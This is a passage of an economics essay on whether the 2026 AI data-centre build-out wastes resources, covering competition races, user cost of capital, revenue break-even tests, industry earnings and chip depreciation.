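Thompson accepts that chips are a poor fit for this argument. He says most hyperscalers spread the cost of chips over about five years, and he thinks even that may be too long. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, makes this his main objection. Telecom companies could keep the same fiber in the ground and upgrade the electronics at either end, so one round of spending served several generations of technology. Frey (2025) writes in *The AI Bubble’s Shaky Math* that AI companies are "running on a treadmill" because they have to keep replacing the most expensive part.

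Data centres built to train AI may not be much use for anything else either. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School points out that companies build them where land and power are cheap, often far from the people who use ordinary data centres. The chips are good at mathematics but bad at storage and backup. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, he said it was hard to imagine another use for such a building "in the middle of Louisiana".

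Greenstein's point about distance is weaker if the data center's alternative use is also AI. A reader of the article replied that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes about half a second to begin an answer. A remote site built to train models could therefore answer most questions almost as well as a nearby one. But if people stopped wanting AI altogether, the site's location would become a serious problem.

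The historian Margaret O'Mara was more hopeful, and told Transformer that the data centres would certainly be worth something to someone. That is surely true, but an investment can be wasteful even if the assets keep some value. If data centres took $60 billion of resources to build and are worth $10 billion, $50 billion has been wasted. Goswami's claim that the infrastructure will probably outlast the firms paying for it also doesn't show that it will be worth the resources it took. The claim seems doubtful for the largest buyers, too, since Microsoft is likely to be in business for more than six years, longer than its chips can be expected to last.

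Perez does not think her theory covers AI data centres. In her account, infrastructure such as canals, railways and the telegraph matters because it opens up much larger markets. Bubbles help build it, she argues, because a network earns little until most of it exists, and investors will fund the whole network in advance only during a mania. She told Transformer that AI data centres are production capacity, comparable to very expensive steel plants, and that their owners will sell the output over an internet that already exists.

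Under her distinction, data centres can still be worth far more than they cost, as a steel plant can, but the main reason for welcoming a bubble no longer applies. A data centre can serve customers as soon as it has power and chips, whether or not anyone builds the next one. Companies can therefore add capacity as demand grows, without needing investors to lose money on a complete system first.

Thompson responds to the problem of short-lived chips by pointing to the other assets companies are building during the boom. Microsoft's Amy Hood said in late 2025 that the company had been short of space and power more than of chips, and that the assets it was building to provide space and power would last 15 to 20 years. Thompson thinks new power plants could be the boom's best legacy, because American electricity generation had grown little for two decades. Cheap power might lead to inventions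 that nobody has yet had a reason to attempt.

Long-lived assets make up a larger share of the real cost than of the price. The building, substations and grid connection account for a little under a third of the model campus's price. Nearly all the rent is in the price of the computers, so once rent is subtracted, these assets account for about 45 per cent of what society has put into the campus. Frey's treadmill is real, but it uses less labour and material than one would infer from the spending figures. How much this helps depends on whether anyone wants a building with liquid cooling and a very large power supply after the AI companies leave.

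Power plants are easier to reuse if they are connected to the grid, because electricity is the same whoever buys it. Solar and nuclear plants would be the most valuable to take over, since they cost little to run once built. A gas plant's next owner would have to keep buying fuel, and the plant would pollute the air nearby.

Thompson also counts the chip factories that TSMC and Samsung are building in the United States, which would make the country less dependent on Taiwan. This example is weaker because federal subsidies had already encouraged such factories. The price of AI chips also includes the wear on the factories that make them, so only a factory's remaining value after the boom can count as an extra benefit. That value could be substantial if the owner can switch to making chips for phones and cars. But the benefit of depending less on Taiwan would go mainly to the United States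 and its allies, and some of it would come at Taiwan's expense.

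## Whether competition between AI firms causes too much building

Companies can build too much even if there is no bubble and they all forecast demand correctly. The $100 billion ledger counted the data centres' earnings as payment for something new. If some of those earnings would otherwise have gone to a rival, a data centre can make a profit for its owner and still cost society more than it adds. Companies also ignore benefits they cannot charge for, which leads them to build too little. Two studies from 2026 compare these effects and reach opposite conclusions.

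### Competing for a transfer

In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, first published in 1967, the economist Gordon Tullock (2008) pointed out that a transfer can lead to real costs even though it uses up no resources itself. A stolen radio works as well for the thief as it did for the owner. But the chance of stealing one leads some people to spend time on burglary and households to buy locks, and that time and those locks are costs to society. Tullock was responding to studies that found monopolies and tariffs almost harmless. Those studies treated a monopoly's profit as a transfer from its customers and left out what companies would spend to become the monopolist.

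The same reasoning applies to the roughly $210 billion of economic rent in this year's AI spending. Paying the rent uses up no resources, but the prospect of earning it gives other companies a reason to design rival chips. Some of that engineering duplicates Nvidia's, and some will give buyers better or cheaper chips.

Tullock later described this kind of competition as a lottery. Suppose n firms compete for a prize worth W, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals spend y in total expects to make

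W × x/(x + y) − x

Each extra dollar buys a slightly better chance. The firm stops when another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens where W × y/(x + y)² = 1. If the firms are all alike, each spends W(n − 1)/n², so

total spending = W × (n − 1)/n

Five firms competing for a prize of $1 trillion would therefore spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in all. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 billion, which leaves an expected profit of $40 billion. If they all halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and each firm's expected profit would rise to $120 billion, but no firm would gain by cutting its spending alone.

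| One firm's expected profit, $ billion | Each rival spends 80 | Each rival spends 160 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm spends 80 | 120 | 31 |
| The firm spends 160 | 173 | 40 |

The firm does better by spending $160 billion, whichever amount its rivals choose. Goswami describes the AI boom as a strategic trap of this kind, in which heavy investment is each large company's best choice and the trap doesn't require anyone to be irrational.

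With two firms, total spending would be half the value of the prize, and with ten it would be nine tenths. If the largest spender were certain to win, total spending would on average equal the full value of the prize. Rational firms would not plan to spend more than that in total, but the result could still look like a burst bubble, because four of the five firms would lose $160 billion each even though all of them had judged their chances correctly.

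### When the race is a waste

Society's loss from the $800 billion depends on what the money buys. If 29 per cent of it is rent to suppliers, as in the middle estimate for the model campus, the race uses about $570 billion of real resources. If the firms were lobbying a government for a monopoly, all of those resources would be lost, because the spending would only decide who got the monopoly.

An AI company that loses the race still owns its data centre and can rent it to the winner, which will probably need more capacity. If five firms build equal capacity and all of it ends up in full use, the race may have wasted very little. If customers only ever need one firm's worth, four fifths of the resources have been wasted.

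The cost of training a model is harder to recover. Five companies that train similar models each use electricity and researchers' time, and the weaker models may find few customers. But even a company that expects to lose to its competitors may do useful research that others can copy.

### Spending to protect a monopoly

The race is more likely to be wasteful if firms are competing for profits that somebody already earns. This is the case if DeLong is right that Google, Facebook and Amazon are spending to defend their existing businesses. He adds that Apple may join in if it decides that its current reliance on privacy and on running AI on the phone does not protect its profits.

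An established company often has more to lose from competition than a newcomer has to gain, as the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in 1982, using the example of patents. Suppose a search company expects future profits worth $100 billion. If a rival entered, each would make $30 billion, and lower prices would pass much of the other $40 billion to advertisers and users. The rival would spend up to $30 billion to get in, but the search company would spend up to $70 billion to keep it out. If the search company succeeds by spending $35 billion, it has used up resources to keep prices high.

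Society still gains something if the $35 billion also pays for a useful free assistant, as DeLong expects.

His explanation fits some companies better than others. About two thirds of Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 went to its cloud division, which sells computing to other businesses. That looks more like an ordinary attempt to make money from AI than a defence of its retail business. Meta, which earns nearly all its income from advertising, fits the explanation better.

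### Why companies may build too little

In the $100 billion ledger, investors lost $50 billion while suppliers and users together gained $60 billion. Investors who expected that loss would not pay for the data centres, and society would miss out on a net gain of $10 billion.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986) worked out when competition leads to too many firms and when it leads to too few in *Free entry and social inefficiency*. In their model, any firm can enter a market by paying a fixed set-up cost. Too many firms tend to enter if they all sell the same product at a price above the cost of making one more unit. A new firm counts all its sales as a gain, but some of them replace sales that existing firms would have made at a profit. Economists call this business stealing.

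In one of their examples, three firms would be best for society, but seven enter. If set-up costs $1 billion per firm, three firms would each make a $3 billion profit. That attracts four more firms, and then nobody makes a profit. Users gain $6.5 billion from lower prices, but the original three firms lose their combined $9 billion profit, so society is $2.5 billion worse off. This is because the four newcomers spend $4 billion on set-up but add output worth only $1.5 billion.

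The market has more than twice as many firms as it should, yet society loses less than a tenth of what the market could have been worth. Heavy overbuilding can therefore do much less damage than one would expect from the amount spent on it.

The result can reverse if the firms sell different products. A firm that offers something new gives users a benefit that it cannot fully charge for, and it ignores that benefit when deciding whether to enter. Michael Spence showed in 1976 that this can lead to too few firms. With the kind of demand Spence assumed, this benefit always outweighs business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston found other kinds of demand for which business stealing is always larger, so whether too many firms enter depends on the market.

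The argument that competition produces too many firms applies best to companies that rent out computing, because an hour on a particular chip is much the same whoever owns it. AI models differ more from one another, so Spence's argument may apply to them.

### A race for a few dominant positions

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, finds that AI companies are building far too much. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published it in July. The paper describes a contest like Tullock's, but with several winners, who will share most of the market.

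Each company in the model decides how much to invest without considering that its spending reduces its rivals' chances. It can get a head start by committing money before anyone knows how much customers will pay for AI. Some of the money comes from debt and some from circular deals. In a typical circular deal, a chip maker buys shares in an AI company, which promises to buy the chip maker's products.

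Rungcharoenkitkul based the model's numbers on company accounts and disclosed deals. In a baseline that the paper calls conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. This rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in less new business. A company that adds capacity then has to take more of its revenue from rivals.

If companies invest 1.5 times the efficient amount, a third of their spending is excess. The five hyperscalers expect to spend about $800 billion in 2026, so the excess would be about $270 billion. The waste would be smaller, because the $270 billion includes suppliers' economic rent and the extra data centres would be worth something. The other two thirds of the spending could also be worth far more than it costs, so society could still gain from the build-out as a whole.

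In the model, the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely, and larger booms end in deeper busts. If revenue disappoints, heavily indebted companies have to sell specialised hardware when few others want it, which pushes its price down further. Companies that have borrowed more lose more. One company's failure can also spread to others through their shares in one another and their purchase commitments. Only a large gain in productivity from AI can sustain the boom.

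The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses this kind of model to compare two scenarios for companies' investment between 2025 and 2030. In the first, AI brings in all the revenue companies hoped for. In the second, AI is only half as productive and some of the financing disappears. The industry's surplus shrinks as companies invest more, and can become negative if AI falls short of expectations.

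The report defines this surplus as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service. This is a poor measure of society's gain because it subtracts interest payments and suppliers' rent, which are largely transfers, and leaves out user surplus.

Leaving out the effect on users can reverse the answer to whether competition causes too much building. Suppose four companies have spent $100 billion each on data centres that earn $600 billion in total after running costs. A fifth company spends another $100 billion, total earnings rise to $640 billion, and the five share them equally. The newcomer makes $28 billion after paying for its data centres. The other four earn $88 billion less between them, and the effect on society depends on why their earnings fell.

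| $ billion | Newcomer | Rivals | Users | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices fall and all data centres stay full | +28 | −88 | +99 | +39 |
| Prices hold and some capacity sits idle | +28 | −88 | 0 | −60 |

When prices fall, existing users save the $88 billion that the rivals lose, and new users gain roughly $11 billion if the demand curve is a straight line. The companies' accounts are identical in the two cases. If Rungcharoenkitkul's efficient amount is the amount that maximizes the industry's surplus, then some of the excess building hurts AI companies but benefits everyone else.

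### Business stealing between models

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) concludes that AI companies invest too little in improving their models. The paper uses weekly data on 358 model versions from 41 companies, from February 2024 to October 2026. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every major AI company and can easily switch between them.

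A company that improves its model takes customers from rivals, who lose the profit they would have made on those customers. It also gives its own customers a benefit they do not fully pay for. The company invests too much only if the rivals' lost profit is larger than the part of the benefit its customers do not pay for.

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the ratio between the two. Let s be the company's share of the market, and s₀ the share of alternatives on which nobody makes a profit, such as open models that anyone can run and that sell at cost. Then

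business stealing ÷ unpaid surplus = (1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s)

Their estimate corresponds to three companies that each have 27 per cent of the market, which leaves 19 per cent for the alternatives. Of every 73 customers who switch to an improved model, 54 come from the other two companies and 19 from alternatives that earn no profit. The ratio is 54/73, or 0.74. For every $100 that customers gain without paying, rivals lose $74, so society gains $26 more than the company does.

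Better open models would lower the ratio further, because more of the customers who switch would come from alternatives that earn no profit. If those alternatives had 39 per cent of the market, the ratio would be 0.51.

The formula cannot give a ratio above one, however, so the conclusion that companies invest too little comes from the assumptions behind it. The data only determine how far below one the ratio is. One assumption is that customers switch from other models in proportion to those models' market shares. Another is that each company sets its prices to maximise its own profit, taking its rivals' prices as given. If companies kept prices above that level, a rival would lose more profit with each customer who left, and the ratio could exceed one.

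Zhang and colleagues tested the pricing assumption by estimating in several ways how strongly customers respond to prices. The ratios ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, which supports their conclusion, but none of the estimates comes from an experiment that varied prices.

The formula also assumes that rivals do not change their investment in response. To check whether this matters, the three economists simulated two companies that decide each month whether to release a new version. They estimate that a slight lead over equal rivals raises a company's market share from 27 to 46 per cent, while falling behind by the same amount cuts it to 14 per cent.

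The simulated companies release new versions too rarely, despite such large rewards. When a release costs 0.6 per cent of the market's annual revenue, each company makes four a year. Between six and twelve would be best for society, depending on how much customers value the improvements. If the two companies colluded to maximise their joint profit, they would make only three.

The simulation is limited evidence about the AI race. It never settles into a stable pattern when release costs are between 1 and 3 per cent of revenue. It also takes the pace of research as given, so the companies decide when to release their improvements but not how much to spend developing them.

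### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because Rungcharoenkitkul studies the whole build-out, most of which is data centres, while Zhang and colleagues study the models. A better model can benefit all its users at once, but a data centre can serve only as many people as its chips can handle. Companies could therefore be investing too little in better models and too much in data centres. Policymakers would find it hard to correct one problem without affecting the other, because companies need data centres to train better models.

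The studies also assume different things about what the winners get. Rungcharoenkitkul assumes that a few companies will dominate, and the OpenRouter data partly support this. Anthropic earned the most revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks. But its share ranged from a third to two thirds, and it had to keep releasing new versions because a leading version typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. A lead that costs so much to maintain is worth less than a lasting monopoly, and in Tullock's contest, spending falls in proportion to the value of the prize.

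Neither company accounts nor OpenRouter's records are enough to establish whether competition between AI firms causes too much building. Company accounts show what companies spend and earn but not what users gain. OpenRouter's records show which models customers choose, but they don't cover debt, unused data centres, large corporate contracts or AI companies' own consumer apps.

For data centres, the answer depends largely on whether the new capacity stays in use. When every data centre is full, a new one takes few customers from rivals, because they have no spare capacity to sell. Microsoft said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded its supply, so business stealing is probably a small problem for now. But the BIS warns that shortages can cause overbuilding, because they lead companies to sign long contracts for future capacity. Some of that capacity may arrive after the shortage has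 ended.

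## How much the new capital must earn

A data centre can be full from its first day and still lose money if customers pay less than its owner needs. That amount depends on the price of the equipment, how long it lasts and the return investors could get elsewhere.

### The user cost of capital

Suppose a company buys a server for $100,000, uses it for a year and could then sell it for $80,000. Investors who could have earned 10 per cent on something equally risky need $10,000 for the use of their money, plus $20,000 to make up for the server's lower value. The server therefore has to earn $30,000 that year, after running costs such as electricity. Economists call this the user cost of capital:

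user cost = value at the start of the year × (required return + rate of depreciation)

Depreciation here means the asset's actual fall in value, including any value it loses when better servers appear. This may differ from the depreciation in the company's accounts.

As the server loses value, the return on the money still tied up in it shrinks as well. If the server earns the same amount every year until its owner scraps it, the user cost works like the payments on a mortgage. An asset that costs P and lasts n years, with a required return of r, must earn the following amount each year:

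P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

If investors require a 10 per cent return, a $100,000 server that is worthless after five years must earn about $26,400 a year. In the first year, $10,000 of this is the investors' return and the rest repays the purchase price. By the fifth year, the return has fallen to $2,400.

The same formula applies to the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected the five hyperscalers to spend in 2026. Suppose three quarters of it buys equipment that lasts five years, and one quarter buys buildings and power systems that last 20. The equipment must earn about $150 billion a year and the buildings and power systems $22 billion, a total of $172 billion. If the equipment lasts only three years, the total rises to $250 billion.

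| Annual earnings needed on $755 billion, after running costs | Equipment lasts 5 years | 4 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required return of 10% | $172 billion | $201 billion | $250 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $199 billion | $228 billion | $278 billion |

Shortening useful life by two years adds $78 billion to what the new capital must earn each year, while raising the required return by half adds only $27 billion. Whether the spending pays off therefore depends more on how fast chips lose their value than on interest rates.

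Each later year's spending adds to the amount that must be earned. If equipment starts work the year after it is bought, everything the five firms buy from 2024 to 2027 will have to earn about $557 billion in 2028. If the equipment lasts three years, the figure is $743 billion, even though the firms would already have scrapped what they bought in 2024.

Customers have to pay more than these amounts, because their money must also cover electricity, staff and the AI companies' research. To cover the $172 billion, customers must pay $343 billion if these other costs take half of revenue, or $686 billion if they take three quarters.

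### Why the published tests disagree

Several investors and consultants did similar calculations in 2024 and 2025, when both the spending and AI revenue were much smaller. Their results ranged from $160 billion to $2 trillion and are now out of date, but people still quote them.

| Test | Spending it covers | Revenue needed | Revenue per year for each $100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, June 2024 | One year's data-centre costs, about $300 billion | $600 billion in total | $40, over five years |
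| Kuppy, 2025, to break even | $400 billion in 2025 | $160 billion a year | $40 |
| Kuppy, 2025, for a 20% return | $400 billion in 2025 | $480 billion a year | $120 |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion every year | $2 trillion a year | $80, with five years' spending in use |
| J.P. Morgan, November 2025 | More than $5 trillion by 2030 | $650 billion a year | $13 at most |

*AI's $600B Question*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimates that customers must pay $600 billion over the equipment's whole life, rather than each year. Sequoia took a year's spending on chips and doubled it to cover energy and the rest of the data centre, then doubled the result so that the companies selling AI services could keep a margin of 50 per cent. The total includes no return for investors who wait years for their money. In September 2023 the same method gave $200 billion, which Sequoia thought was $125 billion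 more than the industry was on course to earn.

Harris Kupperman, a fund manager who blogs as Kuppy, assumed a much lower margin in *Global Crossing Is Reborn…*. He spread $400 billion of spending over ten years, which gives depreciation of $40 billion a year, and guessed that a quarter of revenue would be left after running costs. Breaking even would then take revenue of $160 billion a year. A 20 per cent return would add $80 billion a year to the $40 billion, raising the revenue needed to $480 billion. He admitted that he had no basis for the 25 per cent margin, and at 50 per cent both revenue figures would halve. He also charged the return on the full $400 billion for all ten years, although the assets would be wearing out. The mortgage formula, which charges the return only on capital not yet recovered, lowers the $480 billion to about $380 billion.

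A month later, in *An AI Addendum*, Kuppy decided that ten years was far too long. He used three to five years instead, and raised the break-even revenue to between $320 billion and $480 billion, though by his own method three years would give $533 billion. He also disclosed that his funds had bets against AI.

The largest figure comes from Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), which uses the share of revenue that cloud companies can sustainably spend on capital instead of a rate of return. That share is about a quarter by Bain's figures, so $500 billion of annual spending requires $2 trillion of revenue. Bain estimated that the industry would fall $800 billion short, even if companies moved all their computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested all their AI savings from sales, marketing, customer support and research. This ratio suits a mature business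 better than a growing one, because a company that is doubling its capacity may spend far more than a quarter of its revenue for a few years and still earn its user cost later.

J.P. Morgan's test is the most lenient of the five, even though $650 billion a year is about $35 a month from every iPhone user. Ten of the $13 in the table are the investors' return, which leaves $3 for running costs and replacing equipment. Even with no running costs, $3 would cover replacement only if the assets lasted about 33 years. With the mix of assets in the $755 billion example, a $5 trillion investment would have to earn more than $1.1 trillion a year after running costs. The bank presumably treated replacement chips as a separate expense, or assumed most of the assets would last a long time. In January 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management described the $650 billion as the revenue needed on "current AI investments",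 but the original wording, which Tom's Hardware quoted, covered all the investment the bank expected through 2030.

### What AI companies earn now

Kupperman put the whole industry's AI revenue at $15–20 billion a year when he wrote. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made a profit on an adjusted basis, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. By 31 October its run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year, was about $81 billion, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

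That growth is slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by 147 per cent between the first and second quarters and by 45 per cent between the second and third. According to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), the run rate had already passed $65 billion by the end of July, so it rose by at most 25 per cent over the next three months. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) notes that the company warned investors that growth might slow sharply.

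The other figures are older or less certain. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* puts OpenAI's run rate at $25 billion in February 2026, though it has probably risen since. The paper also estimates about $15 billion a year for Google's Gemini models and $1–3 billion for xAI. Adding Anthropic's October figure brings the total to a little over $120 billion a year.

Adding up revenue across the industry can count the same money twice, because AI companies are one another's customers. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a legal research tool. The tool's maker pays Anthropic $60 of that for the use of a model, and Anthropic pays Amazon $29 for computing. The three sellers report $189 in revenue, but only $100 came from outside the industry, and that $100 has to cover all their costs. Catalyst therefore leaves out what the makers of AI tools pay the model companies. Rent for computing should be left out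 for the same reason. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to InterCapital, and a total that already includes the payments from Anthropic's customers should not also include that $15 billion a year.

The cloud companies' results are harder to use for this reason. *AI’s next act doesn’t have to choose* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026) reports that revenue at the three largest cloud providers grew by 48 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and that customers had signed contracts for nearly $1.7 trillion of future services. Part of that backlog is owed by AI companies. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with suppliers that include Amazon and Google. The backlog will be paid in full only if the AI companies' own customers eventually supply the money.

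About $452 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. To keep earning $2.08 for every dollar it spends on computing, it would need revenue of about $220 billion a year, nearly three times its October run rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and could struggle to pay if demand for its products has little room to grow.

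The same ratio gives a rough test for the industry. Suppose that electricity and upkeep add a sixth to the data centres' user cost, and that AI companies pay the whole amount and charge customers $2.08 for each dollar of it. The hyperscalers' purchases in 2024 and 2025, counting only spending above the 2022 level, would require about $165 billion a year from customers. The industry's revenue of $120 billion is almost three quarters of that. But the 2026 purchases would add about $330 billion to the requirement, so revenue would have to quadruple to about $495 billion.

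This test leaves out money that AI brings in indirectly. Meta uses its chips partly to choose which advertisements people see, and many ordinary cloud customers run their own AI programs. Counting this money would narrow the gap, though no published figures show by how much.

### Working backwards from the spending

Wachter and Wachter reverse the test. They assume that the companies invest sensibly and infer how much more productive the companies must expect AI to become.

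A sensible company keeps buying computers until the last one only just earns its user cost. In the model, K is the AI sector's capital, z is its productivity and output is z^(2/3) × K^(1/3). The company therefore stops buying when

⅓ × (z/K)^(2/3) = required return + rate of depreciation

If the right-hand side stays the same, z/K must too, so a company that expects productivity to double will want twice as much capital.

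If the $155 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2022 was just enough to replace the quarter of their capital that wore out or became obsolete each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion, if the forecasts are right. Let g be the factor by which they want their capital to grow. The money must replace a quarter of the old capital, pay for the expansion, and then replace a quarter of the larger total in each of three more years:

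2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (g − 1) + 3 × 0.25g)

The solution is 2.69, so the spending makes sense only if the AI sector's productivity rises by a factor of about 2.7. The required return does not affect this result because it is the same before and after. Depreciation has a modest effect. The factor is 2.5 if assets lose a fifth of their value each year and 3.0 if they lose a third.

In the model, this single jump adds about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030 and raises the AI sector's annual output from $870 billion to $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027.

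The inference fails if the companies are not investing sensibly. Managers can all make the same mistake, as many did when they laid too much optical fibre in the 1990s. The inference also fails if companies are racing to win the same market, even if each company's plan looks reasonable on its own. If five companies each expect to win 40 per cent of a market, together they will build enough for twice the market. Wachter and Wachter raise both problems themselves, and Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* concludes that either would make the estimate of 2.7 too high.

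To see how much a race might matter, the two economists repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factor was 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. So each company must have high expectations even if it assumes its rivals will not survive, but these results do not make those expectations any more likely to be met. Companies could also invest less than AI's productivity justifies, either because their managers are cautious or because they limit capacity to keep prices high.

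The method is a good way to find out what the companies must believe, but it can't show whether the spending is wasteful, because it starts from the assumption that the companies are, taken together, "not destroying value".

### What sceptics and optimists expect

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks AI infrastructure spending is destroying a great deal of capital. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025), he forecast that data-centre spending would never pay off, because AI revenue would grow too slowly and the cost of answering questions would keep rising. He cites an estimate that OpenAI would need $983 billion of revenue in 2030 to support its plans, up from $13 billion in 2025.

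Storm argues that queries cost more to answer because AI models now process far more tokens for each one. The price of a million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to about 40 cents in August 2025. But a typical business query, which used fewer than 220 tokens in 2021, used about 22,000 by 2025. On those figures, the cost of a query doubled from 0.44 cents to 0.88 cents. Storm also relies on estimates that OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on answering queries over seven quarters and earned as little as $6.8 billion.

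However, a longer answer can be worth more, and customers who pay by the token pay more for it. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Storm's view that costs would exceed revenue. He also understated demand when he put ChatGPT's paying subscribers at about 4 million, but 5 per cent of its 800 million users is 40 million, who would pay at least $9.6 billion a year at $20 a month. His forecast about the data centres could still be right, since one profitable AI company is not enough to pay for all of them.

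In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, published on 29 October, the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman (2026) predicts that lenders and angry local residents will force companies to postpone or cancel many of the projects they have announced. The cost of insuring some AI companies' debts against default has risen sharply since the summer, above all for the computing firm CoreWeave, and Oracle is under strain too. New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centres, and regulators have repeatedly refused permits for a gas pipeline to Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

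Krugman's point about lenders applies better to Oracle and CoreWeave than to the largest firms. According to Fortune (2026), J.P. Morgan expects the hyperscalers to generate more than $900 billion of cash from operations in 2027, compared with capital expenditure of more than $1.1 trillion. Their existing businesses could therefore fund about four fifths of the spending, but they would have to borrow or sell assets to cover the rest and pay any dividends. Local opposition is a more general obstacle because companies need permits however much cash they have.

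Gupta and Roberts, who work for J.P. Morgan's private bank, which sells investments, expect the dependence on borrowing to ease. They argue that AI revenue will fund more of the expansion as old cloud contracts expire and customers renew at higher prices. One fund made a bolder optimistic argument to Kupperman, that AI companies will collect part of what employers now pay skilled workers. Wachter and Wachter value an average office worker's output at $175,000 a year. The $495 billion that customers would have to pay equals the output of about 2.8 million such workers, or 11 million if AI companies can charge only a quarter of what the work is worth. Those numbers are large but not absurd, since the world has hundreds of millions of office workers.

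### Why failing the test is not proof of waste

A revenue test compares what customers pay with what investors paid, so it leaves out user surplus and treats suppliers' rent as a cost.

If the equipment lasts five years, investors need $172 billion a year on the $755 billion. But if 43 per cent of the equipment's price is rent to suppliers, as in the middle estimate for Nvidia-based servers, a return of only about $107 billion a year would cover the resources used. Revenue of $120 billion after running costs would therefore be far less than investors need, but no capital would be wasted, provided the revenue came from new services that did no unpriced harm. If users also got $40 of surplus for every $100 they paid, as in the earlier $100 billion ledger, revenue of $77 billion would be enough to avoid waste.

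Kupperman named his first post after Global Crossing, a fibre-optic company that went bankrupt, and noted that people still use its fibre. He nevertheless called AI spending "capital destruction" because investors would lose money.

A company can report a loss without using up any resources. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion over six months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the loss arose because the company's rising share price increased the value of notes it had issued to investors. Its cash flow over the same period was positive, at $3.9 billion.

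Krugman writes that under current plans much of the money would probably "have been wasted", and says the most obvious reason for low profits is competition from cheaper Chinese models. Lower prices alone would only move money from investors to users. But if the Chinese models do the same work with far fewer chips, some American data centres will stand idle, and the labour and materials used to build them will have been wasted.

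Passing the test also doesn't prove that the spending was worthwhile, because the test ignores business stealing and harm to outsiders. Storm makes a more relevant argument when he lists what the same resources could have provided, such as a better electricity grid, cleaner energy and social services. But the spending was wasteful only if those alternatives were worth more than what AI's users receive, and he cannot show that with revenue figures.

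## How fast chips and models lose their value

If the equipment that the five hyperscalers buy in 2026 lasts three years instead of five, they have to earn $78 billion more from it each year to satisfy investors. Companies and their critics disagree about which lifetime is realistic, partly because they use "depreciation" to mean different things.

Chips wear out slowly. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites records from a research cluster with 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, and 608 of the newer H100s. Its operators replaced 0.36 per cent of the A100s and 0.82 per cent of the H100s a year, though these rates are rough because they reflect only six replacements. The often-quoted failure rate of 9 per cent comes from Meta's count of interrupted training jobs, and a restart fixes most of the memory errors behind such interruptions. Google and Microsoft also kept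 older Nvidia chips in their clouds for seven to nine years, and the chips still worked when the companies retired them.

Obsolescence is the value an asset loses because something better is available. An old chip computes as fast as it did when it was new, but a newer one does more work with the same electricity, so customers will pay less for an hour on the old one.

An asset's accounting life is the period over which a company expects to use it and spreads its cost. A $60,000 server with a six-year life adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses, and one with a three-year life adds $20,000. The total is $60,000 either way, so the choice of accounting life changes when the company reports profits but not how much it spent.

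Economic depreciation is the value an asset loses as it ages, through both wear and obsolescence. In 1981 Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff estimated it from the prices of used assets, by comparing assets of different ages on the same date. Suppose a company paid $100,000 for a server a year ago and could now sell it for $85,000, while a new one costs $110,000. Depreciation is $25,000, the difference in price between the old server and the new one. The company has lost only $15,000 because server prices in general rose by $10,000, a change economists call revaluation. Hulten and Wykoff also allowed for assets that had already been scrapped, since counting only the surviving ones would understate the rate of depreciation.

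### Burry's accusation

Most of the large cloud companies now depreciate their equipment over more years. According to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*, Alphabet and Microsoft extended the period from three years in 2020 to six by 2023. Amazon went from four to six by 2024, and Oracle from five to six. Meta moved to five and a half years in January 2025 and expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion.

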